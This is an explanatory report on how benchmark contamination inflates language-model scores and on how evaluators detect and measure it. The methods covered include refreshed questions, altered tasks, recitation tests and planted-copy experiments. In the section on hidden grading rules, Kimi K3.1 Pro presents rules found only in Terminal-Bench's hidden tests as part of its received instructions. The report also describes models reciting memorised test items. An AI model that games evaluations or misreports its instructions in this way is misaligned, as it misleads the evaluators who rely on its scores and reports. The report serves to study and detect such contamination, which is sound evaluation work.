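MathArena has since retired its competitions because models solved nearly everything in them. It now takes its questions from new research papers, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). In its main set, ArXivMath, models must give the exact answer to a problem solved in one of the papers. A second set tests whether models claim to prove false statements, and a third requires computer-checked proofs. The team adds new questions regularly and drops ArXivMath editions after three months. Models have no internet access, so they can't look up the papers. In results up to October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 80.6%, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reaches 54%. A year earlier, the top score was just under 20%.

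Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores on editions of their benchmark from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", which they take as evidence that refreshing the questions limits contamination. But a language model drafts the questions from papers, and that may be enough to hide a drop in scores on the newer editions.

### Rewriting can remove the step

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. They tested eight models with cutoffs inside that period. Scores did not fall after the cutoff. They rose by 2.19 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. (The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the eight models' results as independent although they answered the same questions.)

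Then they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, and most scores fell after the cutoff. Three models lost 0.7 to 2.3 points on 400 of the papers, and three others lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on papers from an earlier benchmark. The falls are small but go in the opposite direction. A model that remembers an abstract can fill in a missing word, but it still has to do most of the reasoning to derive a result from the paper.

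The same thing happened with LiveCodeBench when Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 of its problems so that the same algorithm still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a step on the original wording but showed no clear step on the reworded problems. Rewording questions about news events from Wikipedia had a weaker effect, reducing GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0. That test is also harder to interpret, because a model can't know about events after its cutoff and should do worse on them even if it has never seen a test question.

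A smaller experiment used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public, and 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, the researchers ranked 10,000 training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Some of this difference may arise because fill-in-the-blank questions repeat the paper's own words. The rewritten questions also kept some connection to their sources, since 17.5% is far above the 0.01% expected by chance.

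A missing step can therefore have three causes:

- The model never saw the earlier questions or their source material.
- It saw them, but this did not help with the questions as worded.
- The newer questions are easier, which hides a real loss.

A control can test for the third cause. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suspect something like it in their own data, because newer papers may contain more trivial results. If the control's score stays level, the evaluator can conclude that exposure did not noticeably inflate the model's score on these questions. This is the best reading of MathArena's consistent results. But Zhang, Dev and colleagues stress that a level score does not show that the training data is clean. The same model could still have an inflated score on a benchmark that copies its questions word for word from the web.

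### New text that the model has already seen

One way to avoid the effects of question-writing is to use no questions. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well base models predict newly published text. They tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. A model that gives each next token a high probability could be used to store the text in fewer bits, so the score is a compression rate:

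$$\text{compression rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{8 \times \text{bytes in the text}}$$

A lower percentage is better. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, averaged 6.00%, which means that a 1,000-byte text would compress to about 60 bytes. The method needs no grader, and nobody has to judge whether one question is as hard as another. It does not suit chat models, because it can't measure what they learned from training to follow instructions.

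Tan and colleagues warn that a model may have already seen the content of a recently published test. Stated publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, and the model may have trained on an earlier copy of the same content. For example, a news story can reuse an agency report, and a new program can contain old code. The risk also grows as a test set ages, because later models may train on it.

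Competition problems can have earlier versions too. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 contest problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these nine were easy, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results. An evaluator can run the same search on any fresh set and recalculate the gain without the questions that have similar versions online.

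## Changing familiar questions slightly

An evaluator who has no new questions can edit the ones a model may have seen. They change a number, a requirement or a starting file, work out the new correct answer, and run the model on both versions. A model that solved the original from memory will tend to fail the edited version, because the memorized answer is now wrong. Editing questions takes much less work than writing a new set like GSM1k.

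A drop in score after a question is edited shows that a model relied on familiarity with the original only if the edited version is equally hard. Take the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?", whose answer, 5,050, appears in many textbooks. If we change 100 to 120, the answer becomes 7,260, but the method is the same and the arithmetic is about as easy. A model that gets the first question right and the second wrong probably knew the answer rather than the method. If we instead change "whole numbers" to "prime numbers", the answer becomes 1,060 and the usual shortcut no longer works, so the new question is harder even for someone who has seen neither version. A model's score could fall after this edit even if it had no memory of the original.

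### Early tests in mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 problems. They reported that scores fell when only the numbers changed, though the strongest models lost little, and that each model's score varied noticeably from set to set. They also made some problems harder by adding clauses. In another variant, they inserted a remark that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. This drop is weak evidence that the models relied on familiarity with GSM8K, because an irrelevant remark can mislead a model on a new problem too.

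Chance could explain much of the result for changed numbers. A model that gets 90% of problems right has a standard error of 3 points on a set of 100. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores will each be about 2.25 standard errors from 90% on average, so the scores would typically span 13 or 14 points even if every set were equally hard. The span would be somewhat smaller if the model always solved some templates and always failed others. The score on the 100 original problems is just as noisy, so a fall of a few points from that score is weak evidence of memorisation. A similar fall in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 100 originals. Larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers in GSM1k.

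*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested the two sorts of edit separately. It takes 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gives each a simple edit that keeps the original solution method valid and a hard edit that makes it fail. On the hard edits, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 percentage points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Huang, Guo and colleagues found that models sometimes applied the original method without checking that it still worked. That is a real weakness, but any difficulty the edits added would also have contributed to the drops.

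### Altered software tasks

By 2024 the best models already solved over 90% of GSM8K. A more recent test of this kind, DeepSWE from the company Datacurve, has 113 long programming tasks in 91 active open-source projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which limits contamination. They also wrote the graders by hand, to check what the finished program does rather than how the agent wrote it.

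In October 2026, Gavin and Justin Lo, who founded the software company unLAP, published MaxxBench, an altered version of DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how they changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase filenames. Small edits like this sharply reduced many agents' scores.

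Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two recent models, running both versions of the 89 tasks in the same harness:

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, % | 75.8 | 83.8 | 8.0 |
| Altered tasks, % | 62.5 | 68.0 | 5.5 |
| Level drop, points | 13.3 | 15.8 | |

Each score is the share of attempts that passed. Models made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Qin and colleagues counted only attempts that the benchmark's own grader had scored. The published percentages imply that this excluded at least four of Kimi's attempts at the original tasks and two of DeepSeek's at the altered ones. If those were the only exclusions, counting them as failures would lower either score by less than a percentage point.

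The level drops equal about 12 tasks for DeepSeek and 14 for Kimi. If we treat the original and altered tasks as unrelated and ignore the repeated attempts, the drops are 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. Both simplifications overstate the error, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Qin and colleagues conclude that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks.

### What happened to Kimi's lead

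Gain retention is 5.5 divided by 8.0, or 0.69. In log-odds it is 0.48, so the lead shrank on either scale. But the 2.5-point drop equals only about two tasks out of 89.

Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives Kimi's lead a standard error of about 4.2 points on the original tasks and 5.1 on the altered ones, so the change in the lead has a standard error of about 6.6 points. That figure is too high, because each model attempted every task more than once and the altered tasks resemble the originals. But if the true figure were half that, 3.3 points, the change would still be less than one standard error. Even if we treat the original eight-point lead as exact, the 95% interval for the share of the lead retained would then run from about −0.1 to 1.5, so the lead could have disappeared, held in full or grown.

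More attempts at the same tasks would help only up to a point, because 89 tasks is a small sample. To detect a true shrinkage of 2.5 points in four out of five experiments, an evaluator would need about 1,200 tasks with the smaller standard error and nearly 4,900 with the larger, while DeepSWE has only 113. The replication is therefore reasonable evidence that both models do worse on the altered tasks, but it can't establish whether Kimi's advantage over DeepSeek depends on familiarity with the originals.

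### Are the altered tasks harder?

An added requirement gives an agent one more way to fail. Suppose an agent that would have passed the original task has an 82% chance of also meeting the new requirement. DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to 62.2%, and Kimi's from 83.8% to 68.7%. Both results are within a point of the measured scores, even though this example assumes that neither model has seen the tasks before. Kimi's lead would also shrink, from 8.0 points to 6.6, because both scores are multiplied by 0.82.

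However, a rule about lowercase filenames is easy to follow, and capable agents should not miss it 18% of the time. If most of the edits are that simple, added difficulty does not explain the failures well. But the agents might also fail out of habit. An agent that has written thousands of programs with capitalised filenames may capitalise them again, even if it has never seen this task. Such an agent doesn't follow instructions well enough, but its score on the original tasks would still hold on fresh ones with ordinary requirements.

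Errors in the updated tests could also cause the drop. Each edit to a question requires a matching change to the grader, and a mistake in that change can make correct solutions fail. An evaluator should have someone read a sample of the failed solutions before attributing the drop to the models.

It is also easy to run the original tests on the failed solutions. If a solution passes every old test and fails only where the task changed, the agent has solved the old version. If it fails old tests that the edit did not affect, the altered task may just have been harder. In mathematics, the equivalent check is to count how many wrong answers are the correct answers to the original questions. Wrong answers should vary if the new question is just harder, whereas a model that has memorised the original should keep giving the original answer. This check can't always distinguish memory from habit,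 but some cases are clearer. On another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden grading rule after an edit to the task had contradicted it.

An evaluator needs a control to measure the added difficulty itself. A model with a training cutoff before DeepSWE's publication could serve as the control, but it may complete too few of these long tasks to show a drop in its score.

It is better to apply the same edits to unpublished tasks and run the same model on all four groups:

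$$\text{familiarity effect} = (A_{\text{unedited}} - A_{\text{edited}})_{\text{published}} - (A_{\text{unedited}} - A_{\text{edited}})_{\text{unpublished}}$$

Suppose a model falls from 76% to 62% on the published tasks and from 70% to 60% on the unpublished ones. The edits lowered its score by ten points even on tasks it could not have seen, so only four of the 14 points lost on the published tasks come from familiarity. This control also removes the effect of habit, provided that the edits go against the model's habits equally often in both groups. But it needs many tasks, because with 89 in each group, those four points would be within one standard error of zero.

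Benchmark makers can avoid most of this trouble by writing two versions of every task, tossing a coin to decide which one to publish, and keeping the other hidden. Neither version will then be systematically harder, so a consistent drop on the hidden versions must come from exposure to the published ones. Lo and Lo could not do this for MaxxBench because they started from tasks that were already published, so the new version was always the edited one.

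### From altered questions to fresh ones

Even when an edit adds no difficulty, the drop it causes can be much larger than the drop on fresh questions. Take again the model that solves a share s of the questions unaided and has memorised a share m, so that it scores s + m(1 − s) on the original set and s on fresh questions. Now suppose that it gives the old answer whenever it recognises a question. On the altered set it then fails every question it has memorised, including those it could have solved, and scores s(1 − m). The two drops are

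$$\text{original to altered: } m \qquad\qquad \text{original to fresh: } m(1-s)$$

For a model that has memorised 20% of the answers, this gives:

| Share solved unaided | Original set | Altered set | Fresh set | Drop on altered set | Drop on fresh set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 92% | 72% | 90% | 20 points | 2 points |

Altered questions can therefore reveal memorisation in a strong model whose score would barely drop on fresh questions, but 72% would be a bad estimate of that model's skill. The gap between two models can also be misleading. In this example, the stronger model leads by 32 points on both the original and the altered set, a retention of 1, but by 40 points on fresh questions.

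A model can also adapt a memorised solution. If it has memorised a long DeepSWE solution and takes the new rule about filenames into account, it can reuse nearly all of the code and change a few names. Its score on the altered task is then as inflated as its score on the original, so the score doesn't drop. This is a bigger problem for software than for arithmetic, because a small edit to the task usually changes the whole answer to a sum but leaves most of a long program correct. To find out how many points a model would lose on fresh tasks, an evaluator therefore has to test it on tasks with different solutions.

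## Looking for signs that a model has seen the test

Contamination is only one reason a model might lose points on new or edited questions. An evaluator can also look for it directly, but the choice of method depends on how much access the developer gives. Searching for copies of the test requires the training data. Measuring how predictable the test's text is to a model requires the probability the model assigns to each token. Checking whether a model can complete or recite test questions requires only its output.

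### Searching for copies of the test

If the training data is available, an evaluator can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Some benchmark makers help by adding a canary string, a unique code that should appear nowhere else. Epoch AI notes that an early version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, has one in its task files.

Such a search misses paraphrases, translations and copies without the canary string. It also gives false alarms, for example when a question quotes a law or a poem that appears elsewhere in the training data. Even a true match may contain the question without its answer.

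Few developers publish their training data, so auditors often search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. But a page online today may never have been in a model's training data, and a page that was in the training data may since have gone offline. The flags are also the same for every model, so they can't show whether a newer model has seen more of the test than an older one.

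### Measuring how predictable the text is

Training a model on a text raises the probability it gives that text, so Zhang and colleagues measured the log-probability of GSM8K's questions. But plain or formulaic text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so a high probability doesn't prove that the model trained on the text. The trace left by training can also be too faint to notice. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained a small model on exact, paraphrased and word-shuffled copies of SQuAD questions. The exact copies left the strongest trace and the shuffled copies the weakest.

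One way to allow for text that is easy to predict is to compare different versions of the same question. The method in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question and measures the probability the model gives each version. Four options can appear in 24 orders, so a model that has never seen the question should give the published order the highest probability about 4% of the time. A much higher rate across a benchmark suggests contamination, unless the published order is a natural one, such as numbers from smallest to largest. The method will tend to miss contamination if the developer shuffled the options before training.

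Other detectors compare the whole test with text that the model is known not to have seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detectors on models whose training data is public. In one experiment, they used samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, and four sizes of the Pythia model. Half of the samples came from Pythia's training data:

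| Detector | What it compares the test with | Correct verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Real unseen text of the same kind | 28 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Imitation text from a small model | 12 |
| CoDeC | The same text after another example from the test | 16 |

CoDeC assumes that an extra example helps a model with unfamiliar material but not with material it has memorised. It labelled every sample as contaminated, so it was right half the time. The small model behind Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little data to produce convincing imitations. LLM Dataset Inference did well because it had a suitable comparison set, which an evaluator of a published benchmark rarely has. When the comparison set differs from the test in style or content, the detector can register that difference as contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues got 201 correct verdicts out of 335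 across all their experiments, which covered 25 models.

### Completing questions

Wu and colleagues used truncated questions to show that Qwen2.5 had memorized parts of MATH-500. This test doesn't require token probabilities, but a model can sometimes guess the rest of a question from the part it is given, and a good guess can look like memory. So they also ran the test on questions newer than the model.

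Reddy M and Karmakar had no such control when they audited six models, including the closed GPT-4o. They used the same 513 MMLU questions but hid either a wrong option or the longest word in the question. They flagged a question if the model supplied the exact hidden word or at least half the words in the hidden option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions, five times the share they had flagged by searching the web.

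They put the chance of guessing a hidden word at almost zero, as if a model picked it at random from the whole vocabulary. But people often work out missing words from context. Some MMLU questions ask about two statements and offer all four combinations of true and false, so anyone can deduce the hidden option from the other three. We can't treat 72.5% as a contamination rate without knowing how many hidden words and options the models could fill in on newly written questions.

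DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a fault in the scoring. The model never supplied the exact hidden word in 513 attempts, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. On a separate sample of ordinary MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% right, barely better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute these results to an unusual form of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that their script misread the output of a model that reasons at length before answering.

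The completion test also misses contamination when a model has memorized an answer but not the exact wording of the question. A chat model may answer the truncated question instead of continuing it.

### Reciting questions that are not in the input

A long question is very hard to guess word for word when none of it is in the input. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied this idea to four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The models were Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then made it keep writing until it reached a length limit. A base model tends to continue in the same format, so after its answer it writes more questions.

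ERNIE answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote the next four from the test set, in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the original's typo "examble". In an output on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions matched the test set exactly. Reciting questions in their published order suggests that the model trained on the test file itself, not only on web pages that quote single questions.

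Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, all together. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the reference solution, so a different program that worked did not count. For GSM8K, the final number was enough. These are some of the results, as percentages of each test set:

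| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The WinoGrande matches are probably false alarms. The benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can predict the other. All four models also have similar match rates, including the two that reproduced little else. DROP may have a milder form of the same problem, because many of its questions share a passage. A model could copy the passage from its input and then guess a common type of question about it. The four models' DROP rates are between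 1.9% and 3.3%.

The low rates for HumanEval+ are mostly due to the check missing questions the models had seen. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but usually without the solution that the strict rule required. The limit on output length also causes misses. On MBPP, another programming test, ERNIE could write only 256 tokens at a time and recited the text of 25% of the questions. On MBPP+, which reuses many of those questions, the limit was 1,024 tokens and ERNIE recited 45%. Qin and colleagues warn that a rate of zero does not show that the training data is free of test material.

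### Giving no credit for recited questions

To see how much the models' scores depend on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues recalculated them with every recited question marked wrong:

$$\text{no-credit score} = \frac{\text{correct answers to questions the model did not recite}}{\text{all questions}}$$

They call this the Anti-Hack score. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the results are:

| Model | Original score | No-credit score | Loss |
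|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last under the strict rule, losing 16.6 points. HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA account for 14 of those points. ERNIE is also last, with a score of 60.93, under a looser rule that counts a question as leaked if the model recites its text alone. The WinoGrande false alarms lower each model's score by about half a point, which is a third of DeepSeek's loss.

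The no-credit score is a lower bound because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the recited questions itself. ERNIE originally got all 164 HumanEval problems right but had recited 158 of them, so its no-credit score is 6 out of 164, or 3.7%. This is not a reasonable estimate of its programming skill, especially as it solved all six problems it did not recite.

A better estimate excludes the recited questions by dividing the no-credit score by the share of questions the model did not recite. On GSM8K, this gives ERNIE 17.2/0.199, or about 86%, compared with an original score of 91%. On OpenBookQA it gives 97% instead of 99%, and on GPQA 50% instead of 59%. This estimate can still be wrong, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the recited ones. The model may also have seen the remaining questions, so the no-credit score is a lower bound only if the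 recitation test caught most of the contamination. For example, ERNIE keeps its full 74.6% on MATH-500 whether or not it trained on those questions.

ERNIE is probably not the weakest of the four models. Without the four benchmarks it recited most, and without HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+, it still averages 84.3% on the other 13, compared with MiMo's 81.3%. Its lead over MiMo shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.0.

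That lead was part of the model's launch on 5 November. According to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a Chinese news report, Baidu compared ERNIE with the same three rivals and claimed the best results for a model of its size. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) also recommends the model to researchers as "A clean research baseline", meaning that it has had no further training after pretraining. But a researcher who uses GSM8K to test a new training method on this model could repeat the mistake made with Qwen2.5, where even random rewards seemed to improve mathematical skill. Baidu does not appear to have responded publicly to the recitation results.

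### Grading rules that the agent never received

An agent can also reveal knowledge of a benchmark's grader. Terminal-Bench gives the agent written instructions, then checks its work with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a November 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model presented rules found only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions, which the previous model, Kimi K3, never did.

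Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and another model as the judge. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 (1.6%) for Kimi K3. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. When Qin and colleagues started each model's reasoning with a request to list the instructions it had received, K3.1 stated apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) and K3 on 6 of 66 (9.1%).

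Some of these rules could be good guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 listed the exact ranges that the hidden test allows for all four voices. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so a model might get them right without having seen the test. A guess is a less likely explanation in a task about radioactivity in food. K3.1 considered an extra correction that it thought physically reasonable, then rejected it because the instructions supposedly forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, but the hidden test accepts the value K3.1 submitted. K3's lower rates roughly indicate how often guesses or the judge's mistakes produce an apparent match.

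The rules the judge counted are unlikely to have come from a web search during the run. When the models were solving tasks, the judge did not count any rule that had already appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Terminal-Bench 3.0 did give agents internet access, with an instruction not to look for solutions, and the Terminal-Bench announcement of version 4.0 mentions no change to this. The agent also can't read the tests on its own machine, because Terminal-Bench has kept the grader in a separate container since at least version 3.0.

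Training is more likely, because hidden tests can still be public. Epoch AI reports that the early version's tasks were public on GitHub with their solutions and test cases. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training after pretraining, so that further training must account for the difference between the two models. It may have included the tests or brought out something that K3 had already memorised. If Moonshot used Terminal-Bench tasks for reinforcement learning, the model could also have learned the rules from its rewards without reading the tests. Moonshot does not appear to have responded publicly. In a similar case, OpenAI probed several models for memory of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that they had seen some of its problems in training.

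### How much a clean result is worth

Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a competition to measure how well detectors work on single files of code (*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, 2026). They gave contestants StarCoder2, a coding model with public training data, along with some files it had been trained on and some it had not. To remove easy clues, they kept only files that a simple word-counting program had misclassified. They tested the entries on new files and on a second model, Mellum, that the contestants had not been given.

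Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen file above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The winner, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on StarCoder2 and 0.753 on Mellum. The other methods, which rely on probabilities alone, scored between 0.56 and 0.61. SERSEM also examines the model's internal activations, so it can't be used on a closed model. The report covers only two teams' methods, so better ones may exist.

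A weak signal can still be useful if there are enough questions. Shihab and colleagues estimate how many an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

Here α is the share of test questions that the model has seen, and e is the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to an e of 0.36, and SERSEM's 0.773 to 1.06. The formula then gives these numbers of questions:

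| Share of the test that the model has seen | Probability method (AUC 0.60) | SERSEM (AUC 0.773) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,300 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 4,800 | 550 |
| 50% | 190 | 22 |

These figures assume a very large supply of comparable unseen questions. If the evaluator has only as many unseen questions as test questions, they need twice the stated number of each. Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula is unreliable when the number it gives is small, as with the 22 here. Benchmark questions are often shorter than code files, which would usually weaken the signal.

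By the same formula, a probability method with an AUC of 0.60 would reliably detect contamination of HumanEval's 164 problems only if the model had seen more than half of them. With SERSEM, the threshold would be about 18%. Either method could miss enough contamination to create a gain of several points.

Recitation is different because a single long, exact match, typo included, is strong evidence that a model has seen the test. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, especially for a chat model that stops after its answer. Evaluators of closed models usually see only the output. Zarzecki and colleagues extended their tests to commercial models and could detect differences only between whole model families. They conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace a developer's own account of its training data.

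Anyone who reports finding no contamination should therefore also report the smallest contaminated share of the benchmark that their check could have detected. An evaluator needs this figure for both models to judge a gain. If it is 50% for both and neither shows signs of contamination, the newer model could still have seen 40% of the benchmark and the older one none of it.

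## How much contamination raises a score

A model that recites test questions has seen them, but an evaluator can't tell from the recitation how many points the exposure added. To measure that, researchers plant test questions in a model's training data and compare its score on them with a clean model's score, or with its own score on questions they left out.

### Copies of MATH in the training text

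In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), on educational web pages. They replaced some of this text with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their worked solutions, keeping the total amount of text the same.

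Accuracy stayed close to that of uncontaminated models when the training text contained ten or fewer copies of MATH. It rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached 100% at the highest numbers of copies. One copy of MATH is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text, and 3,162 copies made up 64%.

The models had not learned mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, no version of the largest model got more than 0.04% right. The models also became less able to reproduce memorised solutions as the temperature rose, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on 1,000 copies. If a model has a 99% chance of picking each correct token, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token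 one only 2% of the time.

A single copy did have a clear effect on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where C is the computation spent on training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without contamination, E was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.7% per token. With 316 copies it was 0.0347, or about 97% per token. Almost every model trained with just one copy got below 3.594, so on this estimate one copy is worth more than any amount of clean training.

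That conclusion depends on extending a curve from five very small models to infinity, and the true floor is almost certainly lower than 3.594. The difference between the effects on loss and accuracy is more useful. One copy visibly lowered the loss, but even ten barely changed the share of problems solved. A detector based on token probabilities could therefore correctly detect contamination that added nothing to the score.

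Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a widely used grader accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions. Its developers released a fix in August 2025, so a newer model can appear to gain on MATH simply because it was graded with a later version of the grader.

### The same copies help larger models more

Multiple-choice scores rise with far fewer copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande, and divided them into groups with the same mix. They kept one group out of the training data and included the others, with the correct answers, a set number of times. The held-out group is a nearly ideal fresh set because the same model answers the held-out and repeated questions, and neither set is systematically harder.

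Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by an earlier study of a model called Chinchilla. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
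| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |
| Gain, smallest to largest | 9.8 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 11.2 | −1.1 |

Four copies of the test added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest's, even though the largest model's training text was 13 times as long, so the copies made up a correspondingly smaller share of it. If the smallest model were the older one and the largest the newer one, the gain would be 19.5 points on a test both had seen four times and 9.8 points on fresh questions. Gain retention would be 0.51 with four copies and 0.39 with 12. At 144 copies, both models score near the maximum, so the test no longer shows the real gain.

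The gain from one model to another can therefore be inflated even when both had the same exposure to the test. In the earlier example, both models had memorised the same share of answers, and contamination hid part of the real difference. Here, the larger model memorised more from the same copies. Applying the earlier formula, s + m(1 − s), to the four-copy scores gives a memorised share, m, of about 10% for the smallest model and 32% for the largest.

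Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found the same pattern in machine translation, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first searched the public training data and removed the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in it. Then they added 1, 10 or 100 copies of each remaining example to the training data. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Contamination raised the smaller model's score by up to about 9 points and the larger model's by up to 30. The improvement was as much as 26 points smaller on the following year's test, which they had not added to the training data, so very little of the largest gains came from better translation.

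These gains required both the original sentence and its translation. Planting only one had small and inconsistent effects. Finding a test question online without its answer is therefore much weaker grounds for doubting a score than finding both. Contamination also had no measurable effect for languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training data, so a model apparently needs some ability in a language before leaked answers can raise its score.

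### Early exposure fades

Bordt and colleagues also planted questions early in a long training run. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on the copies between its first and second Chinchilla amounts of text, then continued on new text. Every level of contamination still raised accuracy after one more Chinchilla amount, but after five they could no longer detect a difference, even for questions repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design and also found that the effect faded, but 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after five Chinchilla amounts. Forgetting may therefore be less complete than the first experiment suggested.

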